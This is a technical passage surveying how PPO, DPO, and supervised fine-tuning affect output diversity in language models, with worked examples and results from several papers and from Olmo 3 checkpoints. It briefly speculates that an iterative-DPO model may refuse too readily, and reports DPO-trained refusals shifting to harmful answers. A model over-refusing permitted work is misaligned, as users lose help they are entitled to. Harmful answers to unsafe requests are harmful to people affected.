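PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but real training runs stop short of it, and where they stop depends on which answers they trained on. PPO trains on answers the model has just produced, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset of pairs, which may hold only two answers to a prompt that the model could answer in millions of ways. Both methods can narrow a model's output, but for different reasons.

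### How PPO reinforces what the model already does

In each round, PPO samples answers, scores them and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected. A common answer appears in more samples than a rare one, so it receives more of these updates even when the two are equally good. The effect is easiest to see in the plain policy gradient, which PPO refines. If training could adjust each answer's logit (the raw number that a model converts into a probability) separately, the average change in a logit would be proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage (how far its score is above or below the expected score). The table shows one such step, with invented figures, a step size of 1 and no KL penalty.

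| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective story | 1 | 60% | +0.18 | 67.5% |
| Love story | 1 | 10% | +0.03 | 9.7% |
| Gibberish | 0 | 30% | −0.21 | 22.8% |

The love story is as good as the detective story, but its probability falls slightly because the detective story gains much more. A KL penalty pulls their probabilities back towards the original ratio of 6 to 1, but training has to run long enough to undo the drift. The same process may explain the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2.

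The results in Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, partly fit this account. They used PPO to train Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and reported the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solved. In the table, each PPO row adds one change to the row above it. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages within a batch, and a moving reference slowly updates the reference model to follow the model being trained.

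| Model | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 4.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 6.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 5.1% | 12.8% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 6.8% | 13.7% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO beats SFT with 10 attempts and loses to it with 1,000, as one would expect if the model's answers had become more accurate but more repetitive. Xu and colleagues didn't measure diversity or draw this conclusion, and the evidence is thin. The percentages appear to be based on 117 problems, so the fall from 12.0% to 7.7% would be five problems. The full recipe beats SFT at every number of attempts, so basic PPO's limitation isn't inherent in learning from the model's own samples. The moving reference, which loosens the tie to the SFT model, also didn't reduce the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

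### A chosen answer, a rejected answer and everything else

DPO averages its loss over fixed pairs rather than over the model's own samples, so it has no built-in bias towards common answers. A pair whose chosen answer is a rare love story counts as much as any other pair. DPO's weakness is in handling answers that don't appear in the pairs.

Suppose the dataset has one pair of answers for a prompt, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Two trained models divide their probability as follows.

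| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Rejected answer | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Everything else | 0.49 | 0.898 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 50 | 50 |
| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Chance that two samples differ, if everything else is one answer | 51% | 18% |
| Chance that two samples differ, if everything else is 1,000 equally likely answers | 75% | 99% |

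Both models have the same ratio and therefore the same loss, but model B can be much more or much less varied than model A, depending on whether its remaining 0.898 probability is concentrated on one answer or spread over a thousand. PPO's objective distinguishes these cases because the reward and the KL penalty apply to every answer the model might give.

This freedom is a general property of losses that compare two answers. An appendix to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and data on only two of them. Any distribution $(p, q, 1-p-q)$ with the right ratio $p/q$ minimises the loss, so there are infinitely many solutions. The proof is for the paper's own variant of DPO, but the argument also applies to DPO. The solution becomes unique once the data cover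 every answer that the reference model can give, which no dataset of long texts can do.

### Probability that moves to unseen answers

Xu and colleagues turn the same observation into a criticism of DPO. They prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a perfectly fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has further solutions PPO can't reach. In their example, the reference model gives two answers 50% each and a third answer nothing, and the data record only that people prefer the first to the second. DPO's loss is then

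$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for the first and second answers. Any solution with $b = 0$ minimises it, including one that gives the first answer 10% and the third 90%. PPO can't arrive there, because the KL penalty on an answer with zero reference probability is infinite.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. The theorem also doesn't imply that either method is always more diverse. In the example, two samples from the 10/90 DPO solution differ 18% of the time, while two samples from PPO's solution never do. DPO is more varied here, but only because it gives an answer to which the reference model assigned zero probability.

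To test whether DPO finds such solutions by itself, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

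They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and safe answers. The starting checkpoint had learned from a different instruction dataset, so its answers were unlike those in the pairs. A separate scoring model rated 41.6% of answers safe before this training, 55.4% after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. DPO reached 71.8% with extra supervised training on safe answers from SafeRLHF. This supports their view that DPO does worse when the pairs are very different from what the model would write.

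After one pass over pairs of correct and incorrect programs, the DPO model solved no CodeContests problems, even when it could submit ten programs selected from 1,000 samples. Under the same rules, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO solved 22.4%. Xu and colleagues found that the DPO model wrote many meaningless snippets of code. If those snippets don't run, their effective semantic diversity is zero. All these experiments measured probabilities, rewards or success rates, so they show that probability can shift from the responses in the training pairs to other responses, but not how widely it spreads among them.

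### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

During DPO, the average log-probability of the chosen answers often falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It describes the displacement as benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with a single token to say whether it agrees. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO ten times, each time on a different single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

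| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
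| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The last column suggests how displacement could affect diversity, which Razin and colleagues didn't measure. When Llama-3-8B moves from "Yes" to the same word in lowercase or with a leading space, it may use more distinct tokens without expressing any new opinion. When it moves from "Sure" to "Maybe" and "No", its answers may vary more in meaning, but the new ones contradict the answer that the training data preferred.

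Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a one-dimensional example with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, that direction is −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but only the logit of "Yes" has risen. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too, but the same thing can happen whenever the chosen and rejected tokens are similar.

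For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of this overlap, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $h_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer and $h_l$ is the corresponding sum for the rejected answer, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means more similar answers and more displacement. In two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.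 Other researchers have selected pairs to raise diversity rather than to preserve refusals.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites an argument that some loss of likelihood is inevitable. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. If the chosen answers resemble typical samples from the reference model, their average log-probability must fall as soon as the trained model departs from it. The loss is not inevitable for chosen answers that the reference model would rarely write. The identity also holds for any training method, including PPO, and does not show where the lost probability goes.

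### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when training lowers the probability of a rejected token, much of the lost probability goes to the token that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers a token's log-probability reduces that token's logit and raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is token $i$'s current probability, so the likeliest of these tokens gets the largest increase. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

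The next table shows one training step of size 1 on four tokens, with invented probabilities. The step pushes down the unlikely token D in the middle column and the most likely token, A, in the last column.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| B | 10% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
| C | 9.9% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
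| Chance that two samples differ | 34% | 20% | 41% |

Pushing token D down raises A by nine percentage points, nearly all of them from B and C, because D had almost no probability to begin with. Pushing A down makes the distribution flatter. This matters for the comparison with PPO because PPO pushes down the model's own samples, which are likely under the model because it generated them. The rejected answers in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, and many of their tokens are improbable for the model being trained.

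DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. At the first token where the two answers differ, both pushes act on the same distribution, and the terms that favour A cancel. Squeezing therefore can't be the main cause of the single-token results above, which overlap between token vectors explains better. After the first differing token, the two answers have different preceding text, so the rejected answer's later tokens are pushed down with no equal upward push on the same distribution.

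To test their account, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's preference data or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers, answers to other questions and random sentences. The chosen answer became steadily more likely during SFT, but every response they tracked became less likely during DPO.

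This alone shows little about diversity, because a whole response with a log-probability of −130 has almost none of the model's probability to begin with. Ren and Sutherland's other measurement is more informative. It adds up the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO. For a hypothetical answer of 100 tokens, the most likely token's typical probability would have risen from 32% to 53%, whether or not that token made a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why preference-tuned models sometimes repeat phrases, but they didn't sample sets of answers to measure diversity. Eight passes is also long for DPO, and they attribute the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood to running it for too long.

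DPO's push on a pair weakens as the model learns to separate the two answers, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it weakens slowly. After training has increased the ratio of chosen to rejected by a factor of 22,000, the push still has more than half its original strength. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model can already tell apart so easily that further training on them is mostly noise. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) emphasises the geometry of the loss, where the effects of pushing down rejected answers grow fastest in the directions of sharpest curvature. It also treats the "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as the same thing. The two overlap, but the difference matters for diversity because displacement can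 spread a chosen answer's lost probability across many others without concentrating it on a single favourite.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Other responses then lost likelihood more slowly during DPO, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, answers from the model trained on both were preferred to those from the ordinary SFT model 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO on each model. With Claude as the judge, the win rate rose from 47% to 60%.

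### One-sided labels and the missing reward model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify another way DPO can make the policy too deterministic. If every recorded label favours the same answer in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly only when the reward gap between the two answers is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large the KL coefficient $\beta$ is, because a finite penalty can't offset an infinite reward gap.

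A pair's labels can be one-sided even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three will choose the first answer 51% of the time. Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so they are always one-sided. The proof that DPO and PPO share an optimum doesn't cover one-sided labels, because it assumes that finite rewards can minimise the loss.

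PPO starts from the same labels but first fits a reward model to them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit such data, partly because developers regularise them, and so assign finite reward gaps between answers. They consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference. The argument is sound, but a finite gap preserves diversity only if $\beta$ is large enough. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 3 between two answers that the reference model considers equally likely still gives odds of about ten trillion to 1 in favour of the higher-reward answer.

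Their experiments use three abstract actions instead of texts. In one, the data compare each pair once, with $a$ beating $b$ and $c$, and $b$ beating $c$. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave action $a$ a probability of essentially 1 at every penalty strength they tried. In another, DPO drove the probability of the third action, which had never won a comparison, to zero. The dataset printed for this test omits that action, so DPO's loss would have given no signal about it. The real test therefore probably included a comparison that the action lost.

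Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with a squared error and gives the log-ratio gap a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$. With two answers, a uniform reference and unanimous labels, IPO's optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO's gives it 100% in both cases. These tests measure spread directly, but they track probabilities over only a handful of actions, a much simpler setting than a language model. Limiting the gap also doesn't solve every problem, since Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

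### Data coverage and on-policy DPO

If many of these problems come from answers missing from the pairs, better coverage should help. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if the data omit a good answer, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. This can't be literally true of a language model. In the three-answer example, the share of everything else rises from 0.49 in model A to 0.898 in model B, although no pair includes any of it. The theorem is more useful as a description of what DPO trains for. When the pairs omit a good answer, nothing in the loss specifically favors it, so any gain in its probability is a side effect.

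A second result in the same paper describes the optimum in terms of the data. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and the two are independent, the policy that minimises DPO's loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the optimum is $\pi_w$, so the model ends up exactly as varied as the chosen answers. At smaller values of $\beta$, the optimum exaggerates any imbalance. Suppose detective stories make up 60% of the chosen answers and love stories 40%, while the rejected answers and the reference model are split evenly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model writes detective stories 98% of the time.

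In experiments by Pan and colleagues, higher-quality chosen answers consistently improved DPO's performance, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's view that the important property of a rejected answer is how likely the model is to write it, not how good it is. Neither paper covers how the choice of rejected answers affects diversity across samples, which is a separate outcome from performance.

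On-policy variants of DPO close part of the gap with PPO by drawing answers from the model itself. Online DPO does this throughout training. Iterative DPO does it in rounds. In each round, the model generates new answers, a reward model or a person labels them, and the latest model becomes the reference for the next round. In both variants, the rejected answers are ones the model is likely to produce, which should weaken the squeezing effect. However, Pan and colleagues show that if the chosen answers stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current model, training essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen answers rather than resembling PPO.

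In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, iterative DPO raised the share of safe answers to 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, about the same as PPO. But the four-round model scored −2.96 for helpfulness, below both PPO (1.69) and the original SFT model (−2.62). The low score would be consistent with a model that refuses too readily, and refusals tend to resemble each other, though Xu and colleagues didn't examine this. On APPS, another set of programming problems, iterative DPO did not improve on SFT at any of three model sizes.

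Repeated rounds may also narrow the model. If each round reached its optimum with the same reward, it would multiply the previous distribution by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ again, so four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would have the same target as one round at $\beta = 0.025$. Ren and Sutherland give a related warning that iterative DPO could amplify a model's existing biases from one generation to the next. So even if each update on on-policy pairs narrows the model less, the accumulated rounds could make the final model narrower.

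### Could DPO end up more varied than PPO?

DPO could keep more variety than PPO when its pairs contain good answers that the model seldom writes, because PPO rarely samples those answers and so rarely reinforces them. DPO could also keep more variety if the probability it displaces spreads over many acceptable answers. The squeezing effect and one-sided labels reduce DPO's variety relative to PPO's, and both should matter more the longer DPO runs. They might have little effect in a short run at a low learning rate, which could partly explain why Janiak and colleagues found such small gaps between the methods.

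Their DPO model had more varied wording than PPO on every test set but less varied meaning on most of them. DPO would produce this pattern if it shifted probability from one phrasing to others, much as Llama-3-8B shifted from "Yes" to other spellings of the same word. This explanation is a guess because it assumes that long answers behave like single tokens.

The mechanisms may also explain why, in Karouzos and colleagues' pseudolabelling experiment, only the on-policy methods made a very narrow SFT model more varied. Squeezing is worst when a model's distribution is already peaked. An on-policy method applied to such a model repeatedly samples the most likely answer, and whenever that answer scores below average, the update lowers its probability and flattens the distribution, as in the last column of the four-token table. But when Karouzos and colleagues started from an SFT model with varied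 output, PPO ended slightly less diverse than DPO, so sampling from the model isn't enough by itself to preserve diversity.

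## How the supervised stage limits what preference tuning can remove

DPO can only remove variety that the SFT model still has. If supervised training has already made a model's answers nearly identical, the DPO checkpoint will look much like the SFT checkpoint, and DPO will seem harmless. The same method may appear to remove half the diversity of a more varied SFT model. Any assessment of DPO's effect on diversity therefore depends on the supervised stage before it.

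### What a model copies from its examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce the variety in its examples. Most datasets hold only one answer per prompt, so the model has to learn that variety from the answers to similar prompts. For example, if a thousand requests for a ghost story are each answered by a different person, the model learns to write varied ghost stories. If a single teacher model wrote all thousand answers and often set them in lighthouses, the student model will learn to use that setting often too.

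Adding teachers helps only if they write differently. Suppose two answers from any one teacher differ with probability $d$, and no two teachers ever give the same answer. A student that copies an equal mixture of $k$ teachers then gives two different answers with probability

$$1 - \frac{1-d}{k}$$

With $d = 20\%$, this comes to 20% for one teacher, 60% for two and 84% for five. If all the teachers have the same habits, the figure stays at 20% regardless of how many there are.

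There is little direct evidence on the effect of the number of teachers. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which describes a reasoning model for telecommunications problems, compared SFT on worked solutions from one teacher with SFT on solutions from several. After SFT alone, the single-teacher model was more accurate on both test sets (72.0 against 68.0 on TeleMath, and 59.0 against 42.0 on TeleLogs). After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the multi-teacher model was more accurate on both (75.0 against 65.2 on TeleMath, and 75.0 against 72.9 on TeleLogs). The paper attributes this to teacher diversity, and the result is what one would expect if varied solutions gave the later stage more to choose from. But the multi-teacher mixture also matched teachers to the type of problem, and the experiment measured accuracy, not diversity.

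Overfitting narrows a model further, because repeated passes teach it the particular answers in the dataset and make other plausible ones less likely. The MATH-500 checkpoints described earlier lost most of their token entropy this way. Overfitting a teacher model can also reduce its student's diversity. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), an SFT-trained teacher supervised a student token by token. A teacher given five passes of SFT instead of two still had fairly high entropy and wrote long responses, but the student's diversity collapsed and the student's benchmark scores were much worse.

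*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) distinguishes two ways SFT loses variety. A model may ignore rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, or it may forget patterns it learned in pretraining. Using more teachers would directly address only the first problem. The second depends on how strongly the loss lowers the probability of outputs that aren't in the examples.

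### GEM and other changes to the supervised loss

Game-theoretic entropy maximisation (GEM), which Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changes that push. Let $q$ be the distribution of the next token in the examples and $p$ the model's distribution. GEM also uses a sharpened copy of $p$, written $p^{(\tau)}$, which is $p$ at a sampling temperature $\tau$ between 0 and 1. As Klypa and Cherednichenko write it (with the symbol $\beta$, which here has nothing to do with the KL penalty), the loss is

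$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^{(\tau)}}[\log p(y)]$$

Each training update treats $p^{(\tau)}$ as fixed. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second partly offsets its effect on the logits. Cross-entropy alone changes each token's logit in proportion to $q - p$, while GEM changes it in proportion to $q - p^{(\tau)}$.

Suppose the example token already has a probability of 90%, and two alternatives have 9% and 1%. Cross-entropy pushes the alternatives' logits down by 0.09 and 0.01. At $\tau = 0.7$, GEM pushes them down by only about 0.036 and 0.0016, which is a proportionally larger reduction for the rarer alternative. With GEM, the model can therefore learn the example while keeping more of the alternatives it learned in pretraining.

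GEM also has a flatter optimum when the examples themselves vary. If 90% of them use one token and 10% another, cross-entropy settles at 90/10 and GEM at about 82/18. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy computed on the sharpened distribution, so its optimum matches the distribution obtained by sampling from an optimal ordinary SFT model at temperature $1/\tau$. They argue that GEM is still worth using because real fine-tuning stops well before the optimum, and the two procedures stop in different places. When only one token ever appears in a given context, both losses are still lowest when that token has a probability of 1, although GEM pushes the model towards that point less strongly.

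Li and colleagues found that GEM produced more varied output than cross-entropy. But in one comparison, cross-entropy barely lowered embedding diversity below the base model's. This is evidence against the claim that the standard loss inherently destroys diversity, and it suggests that the choice of examples matters more. They also discuss how a collapse in diversity during SFT carries over into preference tuning.

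Klypa and Cherednichenko's loss, TOFU, combines GEM with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. At a typical focal-loss setting ($\gamma = 2$), a token predicted with 90% probability gets about 3% of the gradient it would get under cross-entropy, while one predicted with 10% gets 22% more than it would under cross-entropy. They found that SFT narrowed output across several model families and that TOFU restored some diversity without a loss of quality. Chen, Liu and Meng, however, argue in *SED-SFT* that earlier replacements for cross-entropy balance diversity and accuracy poorly and so leave models weaker after reinforcement learning.

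### Stage-by-stage losses in Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence on how SFT and DPO interact comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model along three lines of training. The tests covered 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

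The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The next stage was DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by a form of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The study removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so its scores measure only the diversity of the final answers.

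The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples with reasoning traces removed. The answers came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The line was then trained with DPO on about 260,000 pairs and with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

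| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Supervised training on the Instruct data raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, so the −38 for Instruct is the loss that remained after this partial recovery.

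The recovery was also uneven. In the paper's scores, the Instruct SFT model was clearly less varied than the Think SFT model on IFEval and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The paper nevertheless describes Think's larger SFT loss as uniform across all 15 tasks.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning has little effect on diversity, because most of these models hadn't improved much on the base model. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97% of the time. The main exception is a code model trained for longer, which solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model. Its programs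 were as varied overall as the base model's, but its correct programs were less varied (0.071 against 0.123).

### Why DPO can look harmless

DPO reduced diversity by 4 points in the Think checkpoints and by 23 points in the Instruct checkpoints. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras explain the difference by the state of the SFT model. Think had already collapsed before DPO, which left little to remove, while Instruct still had variety to lose. A researcher with only the Think checkpoints might therefore call DPO safe, and one with only the Instruct checkpoints might blame it for most of the loss.

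DPO removed 37% of the diversity that Instruct had left, but only about 11% of what Think had left. At Instruct's rate, Think would have lost 14 points instead of 4. Either DPO removes a smaller share from a model whose outputs are already less diverse, or something else differed between the two runs. The averages alone therefore don't establish that the supervised stage limits what DPO can remove.

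Comparing individual tasks is a better test because all tasks within one line share the same model and preference pairs. In the next table, "left" is the share of the base model's embedding diversity that remained after SFT, and "DPO" is the change at the next stage in percentage points of the base score.

| Task | Instruct: left | Instruct: DPO | Think: left | Think: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92 | −48 | 34 | −13 |
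| CRUXEval (predicting program output) | 91 | −63 | 40 | −8 |
| MATH geometry | 91 | −42 | 54 | +3 |
| MATH algebra | 90 | −42 | 37 | +5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 80 | −53 | 30 | −8 |
| Reddit summaries | 76 | −19 | 47 | −2 |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 63 | −44 | 20 | −6 |
| GSM8K | 61 | +21 | 36 | −6 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 53 | −15 | 44 | −7 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 51 | −9 | 44 | −6 |
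| IFEval | 49 | −5 | 55 | −7 |
| WildBench | 39 | −2 | 48 | −2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38 | −13 | 28 | +1 |
| PRISM (contested values) | 35 | −11 | 25 | −3 |
| HumanEval | 27 | −4 | 27 | −7 |

In the Instruct line, DPO removed 42 to 63 points on the five tasks that had at least 80% of their diversity left after SFT, and 2 to 15 points on the seven tasks that had 53% or less. Random error in the SFT scores would create a little of this pattern, since a score that is too high by chance makes the next drop look larger, but it could hardly produce a difference this large.

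The last seven rows are the most useful for comparing the two lines, because Instruct and Think started DPO with diversity scores within about ten points of each other on all of them. On these rows, DPO lowered diversity by an average of 8 points for Instruct and 4 for Think. Overall, the drops were 23 and 4, a much larger gap, so the starting checkpoint probably accounts for most of the difference between the lines. This supports the paper's reading well, though GSM8K, where DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, doesn't fit it at all.

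DPO may remove less diversity from a collapsed model because the model's answers already agree, leaving few alternatives to lose. The paper proposes a less convincing mechanism, in which both answers in a preference pair lie near the peak of the collapsed model's distribution, so DPO's gradient is small. But the pairs come from a fixed dataset and don't move closer together when the model narrows. At the first step of DPO, the model also equals its reference, so the loss gives every pair the same weight in either line. The squeezing effect would even predict more damage in a peaked model.

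Other experiments suggest that the amount of diversity DPO removes depends partly on the starting checkpoint. In the news-summary experiments by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO roughly halved the semantic diversity of a varied SFT model and left that of a very narrow one unchanged. But in the results of Shypula and colleagues, DPO removed far more diversity from Tülu 3 than from Tülu 2, although the two families' SFT models wrote stories judged broadly similar in diversity. A varied starting checkpoint gives DPO more diversity to remove, but how much it removes must also depend on the preference pairs and the training settings.

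### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost diversity was variety among incorrect answers, which is not worth preserving. On six tasks with checkable answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* therefore counts as genuine narrowing only the loss that remains among correct answers.

When only correct answers were counted, most of the diversity loss remained on IFEval and very little on HumanEval. The paper reports that 57–64% remained on the three maths tasks and 38% on MBPP, but its table of average scores suggests a higher figure for MBPP. In that table, MBPP diversity fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the finished Think model over all answers, and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. The second fall is 65% of the first. The HumanEval result is also uncertain, because the base model solved so few of the problems that its correct programs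 are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

For DPO, the relevant comparison is between the Instruct checkpoints immediately before and after it.

| Task | Accuracy | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% → 77% | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.098 → 0.137 |
| MATH algebra | 56% → 51% | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.110 → 0.067 |
| MATH geometry | 26% → 23% | 0.179 → 0.096 | 0.140 → 0.082 |
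| IFEval | 79% → 79% | 0.172 → 0.154 | 0.171 → 0.155 |
| HumanEval | 63% → 73% | 0.112 → 0.095 | 0.109 → 0.095 |
| MBPP | 32% → 33% | 0.111 → 0.073 | 0.098 → 0.059 |

Correct answers became more alike on five of the six tasks, and on four of those five accuracy fell or barely moved. On algebra and geometry, DPO removed about 40% of the variety among correct solutions and made the model slightly less accurate, so the lost variety is hard to explain as the removal of poor answers. Comparisons in the last column are imperfect because it includes only prompts with at least two correct answers, and that set of prompts can change from one checkpoint to the next.

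DPO looks better on news summaries. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, embedding diversity fell from 0.223 to 0.075, but the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference rose from 20% to 95%.

Narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model but by only 0.4 for the finished Think model. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve, but when it was wrong, its other attempts seldom helped. On TruthfulQA, majority voting made nearly every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was meant to expose.

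### Can the training data take the blame?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras conclude that the composition of the data determines when diversity is lost, and they advise developers to avoid using only one or two teachers. The advice is plausible, but their study can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers because it didn't vary the data experimentally. The Think and Instruct SFT sets differ in their teachers, but also in their prompts, whether they include reasoning traces and whether they teach function calling. Instruct's named teachers also all come from OpenAI, so their styles may be similar.

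Instruct was trained from the Think SFT checkpoint, so it continues a narrow model rather than starting separately on broader data. Its rise from 38% to 62% shows that more supervised training can undo part of a collapse, but not how varied the model would have been if it had learned from the Instruct data first. Some of the rise also came with worse answers, as accuracy on algebra fell from 76% to 56%. Worse answers don't explain all of it, because diversity among correct algebra solutions also more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.110.

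Written reasoning might also narrow the answers, since a model that has thought a problem through may settle on one way of presenting the result. To test this, the study suppressed the Think models' reasoning and reported no recovery of diversity. Its scores show little or no recovery on most tasks, but a large one on summaries. The finished Think model's diversity on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.091 to 0.220, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279, while its win rate against the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. For summaries at least, the narrowness depended on how the model answered as well as on its weights.

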